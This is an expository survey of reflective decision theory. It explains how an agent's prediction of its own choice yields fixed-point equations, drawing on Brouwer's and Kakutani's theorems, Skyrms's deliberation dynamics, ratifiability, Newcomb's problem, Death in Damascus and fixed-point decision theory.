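# Reflective decision theory and the fixed-point mathematics it may require

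## Why predicting one's own decision leads to a fixed-point equation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts, given what it believes and wants. In textbook problems, the agent's beliefs are usually about things outside itself, such as the weather, the market or other people. Reflective decision theory deals with agents that also have beliefs about themselves, including beliefs about the decision they are making. Such a belief can change the decision it is about. Someone who becomes sure that she will stay in tonight may go out for exactly that reason, which makes her belief false. For the belief to be true, it has to lead to the decision it predicts, and this requirement can be written as an equation.

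A decision problem consists of a set of acts, a set of states the world may be in, a probability for each state, and a number (the utility) for each combination of act and state. The expected utility of an act is its average utility across the states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose rain has probability 0.3, taking an umbrella gives a utility of 5 in any weather, and going without gives 8 if it stays dry and −4 if it rains. Going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, which is less than 5, so the agent should take the umbrella.

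A policy is a rule that gives, for each observation, the probability of each act. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella gets the average of 5 and 4.4, so randomising gains it nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out that Markov decision processes, the standard model of choice over many steps, also always have an optimal policy that never randomises. They show that there may be no such policy when rewards depend on the policy as well as the act, as they do when someone else has predicted the agent.

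### Two senses of "reflective"

Writers on the subject use "reflective" in two ways. In the first, a decision is reflective if the agent still endorses it when looking back, judging only by what she knew at the time. LessWrong's *Reflective Inconsistency*, a glossary entry on a discussion site about rationality, gives the example of a person who pays 5 dollars for a chance to win 6 dollars on a fair coin flip. The chance was worth 3 dollars, so the next day she should think the purchase was a mistake, even if she won.

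In the second sense, the agent itself is reflective, meaning that it can model its own decision procedure and endorses that procedure. This matters most for an agent that could rewrite its own code. *Reflective decision theory*, an entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, starts with the absence of regret and ends with agents that modify themselves, without marking the change of subject.

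In Newcomb's problem, an agent can endorse its act and still want to replace the decision procedure that produced it. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. An agent that follows this advice does not regret its act by its own standard, since it got 1,000 dollars more than the opaque box alone would have given. Yet *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) observes that the same agent would gladly bind itself to take only the opaque box if offered the chance before the prediction.

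An agent that reflects in the second sense needs some representation of its own deciding. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) represents it with a "reflexive" causal graph. Besides the usual nodes for acts and events, this graph has a node for the decision situation, the beliefs, desires and intention that together cause the act. If the predictor responds to the decision situation, the agent's decision is a common cause of its act and the prediction, and Spohn argues that even a causal decision theorist should then take one box.

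### The self-prediction map

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and let p be the probability it assigns to going left. If a good predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, then an agent that expects to go left should also expect the predictor to have prepared for left. So p affects the agent's beliefs about the world, and these beliefs determine the expected utility of each act. The agent's decision rule then turns the expected utilities into a probability of going left. Together, these steps define a function f, called the self-prediction map, where f(p) is the probability that the agent would go left if it assigned probability p to going left.

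The belief is accurate exactly when

f(p) = p.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. If f(p) differs from p, an agent that understands its own procedure can work out f(p) and see that its belief p is wrong. Replacing p with f(p) may not help, because the agent would then go left with probability f(f(p)), which may be a third number. With more than two acts, p is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, and the equation f(p) = p must hold for every entry at once.

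Economists studied this equation before decision theorists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's effect. If R(y) is the outcome that follows the forecast y, the forecaster needs a y with R(y) = y, and one exists whenever R is continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. In these terms, an agent's belief about its own act is a public prediction, because the agent knows the prediction and can act differently as a result.

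The equation requires only that the prediction be accurate. Professor Procrastinate, a stock figure in the philosophy of action, predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, contrasts him with happier cases. If his prediction helps to keep him from starting, it is a fixed point, just as a colleague's is when she confidently expects to write her review and does. Accuracy also doesn't settle whether an agent may treat the prediction as a reason. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) opens with a friend who has come into money and says that he will probably gamble it away at the track. The paper defends limits on using such predictions as grounds for choice, to distinguish a person who copes responsibly with an expected failing from one who merely gives in to it.

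### An agent that does the opposite of what it predicts

The simplest hard case is a contrary agent, which predicts its own act and then does the opposite. Suppose first that the agent must be certain of its prediction, so p is 0 or 1. Then f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so neither value is a fixed point and the agent cannot hold an accurate belief about its own act.

Now suppose the agent can hold intermediate beliefs and randomise, and that when it expects to go left with probability p, it goes right with probability p. Its probability of going left is then f(p) = 1 − p. The forecast is correct when 1 − p = p, which has one solution, p = 1/2.

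Randomisation guarantees a fixed point only if the response is also continuous, meaning that a small enough change in p makes only a small change in f(p). Garrabrant (2020), in *What would I do?*, describes an algorithm that goes left if it gives left a probability below 1/2, and otherwise goes right. Its map is f(p) = 1 for p below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 from 1/2 upwards. The algorithm can hold any belief between 0 and 1, but none is a fixed point, because f returns only 0 and 1, and f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.

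Garrabrant's algorithm gets its beliefs from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a deterministic program will output, and refines them over many rounds. The probability it assigns to going left still tends to 1/2. If that probability were clearly above 1/2 in infinitely many rounds, a gambler could wait for those rounds, bet on right each time and win without limit, and logical induction rules out such a gambler. With a threshold of P in place of 1/2, the probability tends to P. The individual acts need not look like coin tosses, and the algorithm may go left many times in a row. The beliefs therefore converge to the point where f jumps, although f has no fixed point there.

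### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

Brouwer's theorem, published in 1912, covers the continuous case in any finite number of dimensions. It states that every continuous function that maps a non-empty, compact, convex set in d-dimensional space into itself has a fixed point (*Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a problem page for the proof assistant Lean). A set in such a space is compact if it is bounded and contains its own edge, and convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

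Each condition rules out a simple case with no fixed point. On the whole number line, which is unbounded, the function x + 1 moves every point. On the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, x/2 moves every point because its only fixed point, 0, is excluded. A circle without its interior is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point of it. The two-point set {0, 1} is not convex either, and the contrary agent of the simplest case swaps its two values. Randomisation makes this set convex by adding all the points between 0 and 1. For any finite number of acts, the possible probability lists form a compact convex set (a segment for two acts, a triangle for three), so a continuous self-prediction map always has a fixed point.

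For two acts, the proof that a fixed point exists takes a few lines. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(0) is at least 0, g(0) is at least 0. Since f(1) is at most 1, g(1) is at most 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g(p) = 0 for some p in [0, 1], and at that point f(p) = p. Geometrically, the graph of f is an unbroken curve from the left side of the unit square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal where f(p) = p. With more than two acts, the proof needs more advanced mathematics.

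The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10).

The product vanishes at three places, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true.

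Continuity is a strong requirement for an agent that maximises expected utility, because such an agent switches acts abruptly when the expected utility of one overtakes that of another. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed modelling agents by continuous policies. A reader replied that no such agent can play matching pennies perfectly, because the best reply jumps from one side of the coin to the other as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2.

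Bell and colleagues formalise an older problem with the same jump. Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes there. He predicts each city with the probability that the traveller's policy gives it. The traveller gets 10 for being in the other city and 0 for meeting him. If the policy chooses Damascus with probability p, going to Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and going to Aleppo is worth 10p. The best response is to go to Damascus for certain when p is below 1/2, and to Aleppo for certain when p is above 1/2. When p is 1/2, both cities and every mixture of them are worth the same. The best-response map F therefore returns a set of probabilities for Damascus: {1} when p is below 1/2, {0} when it is above, and the whole interval [0, 1] when it is 1/2.

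Kakutani's 1941 theorem is about maps of this kind. Let F send each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set K to a non-empty, convex subset of K, and let F have a closed graph. Then some point x belongs to its own set F(x). A closed graph means that if inputs approach x, and responses permitted at those inputs approach y, then y is permitted at x. Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every set F(x) has a single member.

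In the traveller's case the fixed point is 1/2, which belongs to F(1/2) = [0, 1]. Either of two small changes to F(1/2) would remove it. If F(1/2) were {0}, as when Garrabrant's algorithm breaks the tie, the graph of F would not be closed, because the response is 1 at every belief just below 1/2 but 1 is not allowed at 1/2 itself. If F(1/2) were {0, 1}, with both cities allowed but no mixing, the graph would be closed but F(1/2) would not be convex. Kakutani's theorem has weaker assumptions than Brouwer's, and its conclusion is also weaker. The belief 1/2 is among the best responses to itself, but a traveller who is indifferent between the cities has no reason to pick that mixture over any other.

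Using Kakutani's theorem, Bell and colleagues show that if the rewards and the course of events depend continuously on the policy, there is always a policy that uses only acts that are best given that same policy. With a single decision and finitely many acts, the theorem applies because some act is always best, any mixture of best acts is equally good, and continuity gives the best-response map a closed graph. The agent's best response may jump as the policy changes, as long as the rewards and the course of events do not. Suppose instead that Death could read p exactly and always went to the likelier city, choosing Damascus in a tie. Then only Aleppo would be a best response when p is at least 1/2, and only Damascus when p is below 1/2, so no fixed point would exist. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases, since a predictor that cannot extract exact probabilities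 from an agent's code can still estimate them by running the code repeatedly, and the estimates vary smoothly with the policy.

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems are topological and derive fixed points from continuity and the shape of a space. A second family, called diagonal, derives them by applying a function to a description of itself. The general form of the diagonal theorems is Lawvere's theorem. *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability* (Bauer, 2019) restates it as the claim that if there is a map from A onto all the functions from A to B, then every function from B to itself has a fixed point.

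### When no equation arises

In the umbrella problem, the agent's forecast of its own act changes neither the chance of rain nor any utility, so the agent takes the umbrella whatever p is. The self-prediction map is therefore constant, and its fixed point is that constant value. The agent finds it by deciding in the ordinary way.

The map can be constant even when there is a predictor. In Bell and colleagues' small-number version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p can expect 10p from taking one box and 5 + 10p from taking both. The difference is always 5, so an agent that compares the acts with the prediction held fixed takes both boxes at every p and has no equation to solve.

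Some philosophers exclude p from decision theory. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, an online essay, collects their statements. Spohn held in 1977 that a decision depends on how much the agent likes each act and what it expects from each, not on the probability of the act. Marion Ledwig made it a principle that an adequate decision model contains no subjective probabilities for acts. On this view, f has no argument. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* objects that people constantly take account of what others expect of them, for instance in diplomacy, and that a theory which forbids an agent to use foreknowledge of itself cannot handle such dealings. Spohn's later models, however, do represent the agent's decision.

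Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the equation in a different way. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor's forecast would change with that output. In the small version of Newcomb's problem, a policy of always taking both boxes earns 5 and a policy of always taking one earns 10, so the agent takes one. This method searches for a maximum, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it needs no further check that the agent would keep its decision after learning it had made it. The method does need an account of what would have followed if a fixed function had returned a different output.

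## Deliberation that stops when the choice no longer undermines itself

When a predictor has tried to foresee an agent's choice, the choice is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. The agent lacks this evidence when it first compares its acts, so it can choose the one with the best expected effects and then find that another looks better. Several decision theorists therefore model deliberation as a series of steps. At each step the agent notes which act it is leaning toward, adjusts its beliefs about the world to match, and compares the acts again. It stops when another step would change nothing, so its final belief about its own act is a fixed point.

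### Causal decision theory and ratifiable acts

Causal decision theory starts by listing the causal situations the agent might be in. A causal situation K determines how outcomes depend on acts. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one with the million dollars in the opaque box and one without. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives David Lewis's formula for the causal utility of an act A:

CU(A) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_O Cr(O | A, K) × U(O).

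Cr(K) is the agent's credence (its subjective probability) that it is in situation K, Cr(O | A, K) is its credence in the outcome O given the act and the situation, and U(O) is the utility of O. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory uses V(A) = Σ_O Cr(O | A) × U(O) instead. Causal utility gives each causal situation K the same weight for every act, while evidential utility weights K by the credence the agent would have in K if it learned that it would do A.

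Death in Damascus, the problem of the traveller who tries to avoid Death, shows how causal utility can turn against a choice. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed it in 1978. Survival is worth 10, as before, but the trip to Aleppo now costs 1, and p is now the probability that the traveller goes to Aleppo. Death goes there with the same probability, so

CU(Damascus) = 10p,

CU(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p) − 1.

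If she is sure she will stay, p = 0. Damascus is then worth 0 and Aleppo 9, so she should leave. If she is sure she will leave, p = 1. Damascus is then worth 10 and Aleppo −1, so she should stay.

Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that agents should choose ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the agent is sure it will do it. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, writes the condition for an act X as

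U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every alternative Y,

where U_X(Y) is the utility the agent would expect from doing Y instead, given that it is sure it will do X. Neither city passes, because 0 is less than 9 and −1 is less than 10. An agent that insists on a ratifiable act has nothing to choose.

### Skyrms's updating rule

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), has the agent change its mind gradually. It starts in a state of indecision, which assigns a probability p_i to each act A_i. The status quo, SQ, is the average utility of the acts weighted by these probabilities. The covetability of an act is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or 0 if it does not:

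cov(A_i) = max(U(A_i) − SQ, 0).

Each step replaces p_i with

p_i′ = (k p_i + cov(A_i)) / (k + Σ_j cov(A_j)).

The positive number k is the "index of caution", and a larger k means smaller steps. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, presents the rule in this form and calls it the Nash map, after the construction John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. After each step the agent also revises its probabilities for the states of the world, such as the probability that Death is in Aleppo.

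Suppose the traveller starts at p = 0.1 with k = 20. Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 8, so the status quo is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. Aleppo has a covetability of 6.3 and Damascus of 0. The new probability of Aleppo is (20 × 0.1 + 6.3) / (20 + 6.3), or about 0.32. Death is now likelier to be in Aleppo too, which makes Aleppo less attractive, and the next steps are smaller: 0.37, 0.40, 0.42. If she starts at 0.9 instead, p falls to 0.64, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.51. Both sequences approach the point where the cities are worth the same:

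10p = 10(1 − p) − 1, which gives p = 0.45.

When p is below 0.45, Aleppo is worth more and p rises; when p is above 0.45, Damascus is worth more and p falls. At 0.45 each city is worth 4.5, so neither is covetable and the rule leaves p unchanged. This fixed point is below 1/2 because Aleppo has to be slightly safer than Damascus to make up for the cost of the trip.

Whether the traveller reaches 0.45 depends on k. Algebra shows that if k is at least 11, she never overshoots it from either side. If k = 1 and she starts at 0.1, she ends up swinging between about 0.10 and 0.88. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of Skyrms's model, advises users to increase k if a run reaches no equilibrium.

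The location of the equilibrium does not depend on k, or even on this particular rule. Skyrms says that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when that act beats the status quo, and raises the combined probability of all such acts when there are any. Pacuit notes that all rules that seek the good have the same fixed points, which are the states of indecision in which no act beats the status quo.

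### Why an equilibrium exists

Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if there are finitely many acts and the agent's probabilities for the states of the world vary continuously with the p_i. The utilities, the status quo and the covetabilities then vary continuously with the p_i too. So do the updated probabilities, since the denominator in Skyrms's formula is never less than k. The updated probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, so the rule maps the set of states of indecision into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one state unchanged.

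It remains to check that an agent in this state has no reason to change its mind. Let C be the sum of the covetabilities there. Setting p_i′ = p_i in the formula gives

p_i × C = cov(A_i).

If C were positive, every act with positive probability would have higher utility than the status quo. But the status quo is the average utility of those acts, and they cannot all exceed their average. So C = 0, and every act with positive probability is as good as any available.

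The traveller's best response still jumps, now at 0.45. But Skyrms's rule does not need Kakutani's theorem, because the agent moves only part of the way towards the better act at each step.

Arntzenius builds what he calls deliberational decision theory on this model. In his main example, which comes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so pressing has a causal utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But only a psychopath would be likely to press, so once Johnny is sure that he will, his credence rises to 0.9 and the causal utility of pressing falls to −89. If he becomes sure that he won't press, his credence falls to 0 and the causal utility of pressing rises to 10.

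Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a maxim he names after Edith Piaf. Johnny can satisfy it by deliberating until pressing is worth exactly 0. That happens when his credence in being a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius prints −80, 9/110 and 10/110 for these three values, but his stated utilities give −89, 1/11 and 10/99.)

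Arntzenius also uses Brouwer's theorem to show that an equilibrium exists, so his argument requires continuity. A predictor who paid only those agents whose final credences were neither 0 nor 1 would violate continuity. He argues that no such predictor could exist, because the dynamical laws of our world are very plausibly continuous. He does not take the steps of deliberation literally, since an ideally rational agent would never hold the wrong credences along the way. In his theory, such an agent is always in equilibrium, and in the best one if there are several.

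The same process can run in several agents at once. Pacuit's *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* gives an example in which Ann chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r. If they choose u and l, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If they choose d and r, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. Ann starts with a probability of 0.2 for u and Bob with 0.9 for l, and each knows the other's starting point. If both maximised immediately, Ann would choose u, which is worth 1.8 to her against 0.1 for d, and Bob would choose r, which is worth 1.6 to him against 0.2 for l, so both would get 0. In Pacuit's simulation with k = 25, each repeats the other's calculation after every small step, and they end at u and l. Skyrms proved that when players share their starting beliefs and all of this is common knowledge, they are all in equilibrium exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash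 equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Newcomb's problem and dominance

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates, because taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking one in every causal situation. So feedback never changes which act has the higher causal utility, and two-boxing beats the status quo until the agent is certain of it. The only equilibrium is therefore the pure one in which the agent takes both boxes with probability 1, and only two-boxing is ratifiable. With k = 1,000, if the agent starts out certain of taking one box, its probability of taking both rises to 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and continues towards 1.

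Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, V is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. People who follow this advice end up richer on average, and critics of causal decision theory count this against it. Arntzenius answers with a case in which the causal theory does better. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90 per cent of the time, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If Mary follows evidential decision theory, she bets on the Red Sox whichever result is predicted, because winning 2 is better than winning 1 and losing 1 is better than losing 2. She then loses 0.70 a game on average. If she follows causal decision theory, she bets on the Yankees and gains 0.70 a game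 on average. The example shows that evidential reasoners do not always end up richer, but it does not explain why causal decision theory should be excused for doing worse in Newcomb's problem.

The dominance argument assumes that the agent's deciding has no effect on the prediction. Spohn rejects this assumption in his reflexive model, where the decision causes both the act and the prediction. He supports the model with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who intends by midnight to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. By noon the reward no longer depends on drinking, so someone who decides at noon will refuse, and someone who foresees this refusal seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that having decided before midnight includes refusing to reconsider, so a rational person decides early, drinks the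 toxin and collects the money. For Newcomb's problem, this means the agent was committed to one box before it thought about the boxes. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

### Evidential deliberation

Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that deliberation would lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes too. A predictor has to base its prediction on something in the agent, and Eells assumed that this is the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires then already has all the evidence about the prediction that its act could give it. Let a be the agent's credence in the million given that it takes one box, and b its credence given that it takes both. If the act adds no evidence, a = b and two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more by the evidential formula as well.

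In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains why Skyrms thought this argument failed. In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher V, which is one box as long as a − b is more than 0.001. The model represents growing self-knowledge by shrinking a − b to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For an undecided agent the gap is large, so it moves towards one box. Shortly before it reaches certainty, the gap falls to 0.001, the acts tie and the agent stops, almost sure of taking one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of taking both.

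Huttegger objects that the agent in this resting state still treats its act as evidence about the million, so by Eells's standard it has more to learn about itself. In his own model, a and b keep moving towards each other whatever the agent is leaning towards, even when the acts tie. The agent may favour one box for a while, but it turns back once the gap between a and b is small enough, and it always ends up certain that it will take both. This result assumes that the agent eventually learns everything its act could reveal. Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

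### Must a rational choice end in equilibrium?

Skyrms (1992), in *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation*, bases the argument for equilibrium on the fact that deliberation can itself produce information relevant to the choice. An agent that stops early misses this information. I. J. Good had proved that a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by learning something before it chooses, provided that learning takes no time or resources, and Skyrms generalised the theorem. If deliberation takes no time or resources and might still change the decision, the agent should continue. If it does take time or resources, the agent may reasonably stop sooner.

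In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce uses a similar argument to answer Egan, who offered cases like Johnny's as counterexamples to causal decision theory. Joyce says Egan misapplies the theory by making agents choose before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. On this view, the 8.9 that Johnny first calculates for pressing the button is only provisional, because it leaves out what he would learn from his own inclination to press.

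This is a good reason not to act before reaching equilibrium, but it doesn't settle what the traveller should do at 0.45, where both cities are worth 4.5 and she still has to be in one of them. Arntzenius does not want her to toss a weighted coin. He argues that people rarely have such a device, and that having one would change the decision problem by adding each of its settings as a further act. He takes the equilibrium to be a set of credences about what one will do. Decision theory then assesses these credences instead of acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least".

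Joyce, by contrast, thinks that once in equilibrium, the traveller may rationally take either act, even though she knows she will wish she had taken the other. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that for many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively sides with Joyce. Joyce's view at least lets the agent settle on an act, but it gives up the promise that deliberation can free her from foreseeable regret.

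Wolfgang Schwarz wants a decision theory to work as an instruction for building an ideal agent, so it should still give a recommendation when no option is ratifiable. He also describes a case in which reaching equilibrium is fatal. Death predicts the traveller's act with 60 per cent accuracy, and Death's sister kills her if she ends up unsure what she will do. The traveller has a 40 per cent chance of survival if she just picks a city, but no chance if she deliberates to equilibrium, because that leaves her unsure. Arntzenius could object that the sister's response is discontinuous, since she spares the traveller only at credences of exactly 0 or 1. But the same problem arises with a continuous response. If p is the traveller's credence that she will go to a given city, the sister strikes with probability 4p(1 − p), and the trip costs nothing, then the only equilibrium is p = 1/2, where the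 sister is certain to strike.

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, argues that the causal theory undervalues being unpredictable. Suppose Death predicts the traveller's act itself, not just its probability. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is still p, so the equilibrium remains 0.45 and each city has a causal utility of 4.5, although she will almost certainly meet him. Someone offers her, for a price of 1, a fair coin that will pick her city and that Death cannot predict. With the coin she has an even chance of survival. By the causal calculation, tossing it is worth the average utility of the two cities minus the price, or 3.5, so she turns it down. A causal decision theorist can defend her refusal, as in Newcomb's problem, by saying that Death is already in one of the cities and that the coin is no better at avoiding him than choosing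 directly. The dispute is over whether she should judge the coin by where Death probably is or by how often people who toss it survive.

Harper objects that deliberation can also stop at a poor choice. In his example, the first player can take a safe 0.6 or make one of two risky moves, L and R. After a risky move, the second player replies with l or r without knowing which risky move it was. L pays the first player 1 after l and 0 after r, and R pays 0.8 after l and 0.2 after r. If the players start with equal probabilities, both risky moves are worth 0.5, so the first player drifts towards the safe one. L and R stay equally likely throughout, so the second player never learns to favour l, and the first player settles for 0.6. But R is not a sensible move, because the best reply to it is r, which leaves the first player with 0.2. Harper argues that a second player who gets to move should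 therefore infer L and reply with l, which would give the first player 1. The safe move is an equilibrium of the deliberation but fails his test of ratifiability.

### Changing desires and imperfect self-knowledge

These models let the agent's beliefs change during deliberation but hold its utilities fixed. Arntzenius argues that you should defer to your future self when she differs from you only in having more information, as you would defer to a better-informed friend with the same aims. That argument does not cover a future self who wants different things. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposes a decision rule for such cases. He lets a strategy depend on how the agent's decision situation changes, including its beliefs and utilities. He argues that neither ordinary optimisation nor "sophisticated choice", in which an agent predicts what it will later do and plans around it, handles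 these changes adequately in general. His rule adds a second-order assessment of how favourable each change would be, so the agent judges which later selves to trust instead of relying on agreement between its earlier and later selves. Someone who expects to want another drink at midnight could then give that desire less weight because she regards the change as one for the worse.

Deliberation also requires the agent to know its current state of indecision, since each step starts from it. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that people identify their own credences, utilities and options only imperfectly. Nobody can tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358 by how it feels. Larger errors can lead an expected-utility maximiser to accept bets it is certain to lose. Suppose Jane has credence 1/2 that it will rain but is only 50 per cent confident that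 this is her credence. She accepts a bet that pays 2 dollars if her credence is not 1/2 and costs 1 dollar if it is, because it looks favourable to her, but nobody with her credences could win it. Isaacs and Levinstein respond with "self-confident" decision theories, which evaluate acts conditional on the agent's actual credences, utilities and options, whether or not the agent knows them.

A small error of this kind does the traveller limited harm. If she always reads her own p as 0.02 lower than it is, her deliberation stops when p is really 0.47. Damascus is then worth 4.7 and Aleppo 4.3, so she stops slightly too far towards Aleppo without noticing. The error matters more for Eells and Jeffrey's argument. Their agent takes both boxes only when its act gives it almost no new evidence about the million, which requires the remaining gap between a and b to be below one part in a thousand.

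## Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

The equilibrium an agent reaches through step-by-step deliberation depends on its starting beliefs. Ann and Bob end at u and l, but with other starting beliefs they would have ended at d and r. An agent that could see all its equilibria at once might instead compare them and adopt the best. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) turns this comparison into a general theory of choice. Abram Demski described it, and Scott Garrabrant named it and supplied many of its ideas.

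Comparing beliefs matters when a belief can make itself true. *When wishful thinking works* (AlexMennen, 2018) gives the example of an ailment that a placebo cures as long as the patient believes it will, even if she knows it is a placebo. She will recover if she expects to, and stay ill if she expects to stay ill. Either belief would be accurate, so she may as well hold the one that makes her better.

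### Two constraints on belief

In FixDT, the agent starts with a function f rather than a probability distribution, which is where most decision theories start. Starting with a distribution is bad for the patient because believing one that ruled out recovery would keep her ill. The function's input p assigns a probability to every proposition the agent has views on, and f(p) gives the probabilities that would be accurate if the agent believed p. The self-prediction map is the special case in which the only proposition is that the agent will do a certain act. The agent must settle on a fixed point of f and, if there are several, on one with the highest expected utility.

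Demski calls the first requirement the epistemic constraint and the second the instrumental constraint. The epistemic constraint comes first, so no amount of utility can justify a belief that would prove inaccurate. If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one candidate. Demski suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own beliefs. If the agent's beliefs don't affect the world, f is constant and amounts to an ordinary prior.

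A function of this kind can also express partial knowledge. Let f₁ encode only that X has probability 1/5, and f₂ only that X and Y are both true or both false. Each changes p just enough to fit its information. A weighted average of the two has a fixed point at which X and Y are certain to agree and each has probability 1/5. Demski claims that every fixed point is like this, but there are others. With equal weights, the agent could be certain that Y is false and give X a probability of 1/10. Then f₁ raises the probability of X to 1/5, f₂ lowers it to 0 to match Y, and the average is 1/10 again. This belief fits neither piece of information, but an agent that wanted Y to be false would prefer it.

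One objection to limiting the agent to fixed points is that some other belief might lead to a better outcome. Suppose the response is f(x) = 1 − x, where x is the agent's probability for an event worth 10. Believing 0 would make the event certain, while the only fixed point, 1/2, gives an expected value of 5. AlexMennen replies that an agent which adopted the belief for this reason would be counting on the event, so it would in effect believe 1, and the event would not happen. This answers the objection for an agent that can see its own reasons, but not for someone who can take a pill that leaves her with the useful belief and no memory of why she has it.

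### Acts as things that respond to belief

To connect beliefs to actions, Demski imagines a robot with a motor that responds directly to the robot's probability that the motor will run. The motor might run with that probability, or only when the probability passes a threshold. The exact rule matters little, as long as certainty that the motor will run and certainty that it won't are both fixed points. The robot then starts the motor by becoming certain that it will run.

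For this robot, an act is any part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities, so the designer does not have to give it a list of acts. Demski compares a typist's fingers, which respond to what the typist expects them to type, to an army's troops, which respond to where the general expects them to go.

If the motor copies the belief, then f(x) = x and every x is a fixed point. AlexMennen points out that choosing the best fixed point is then the same as choosing the best act. FixDT therefore gives the ordinary answer when nothing else depends on the belief.

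*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, reaches a similar view using the example of self-confidence. Someone who believes she is competent works at improving and becomes more competent, while someone who believes she is incompetent may stop trying. The post concludes that the real decision is which belief to adopt. It also describes weakness of will as a failure to predict oneself. A reader objected that a person can correctly predict that he will stay in bed and still wish he would get up. Professor Procrastinate is in this position, and FixDT can help him only if the belief that he will write the review is also a fixed point.

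### A response with three fixed points

Suppose that when the robot expects the motor to run with probability x, it runs with probability

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

This motor exaggerates. A belief of 0.6 makes it run with probability 0.648, and a belief of 0.4 with probability 0.352. The equation f(x) = x rearranges to

x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0,

so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If running the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 4, these beliefs are worth 4, 7 and 10, and the robot should be certain that the motor will run. When utility depends only on whether the motor runs, expected utility is a straight-line function of x, so 1/2 can never beat both of the others.

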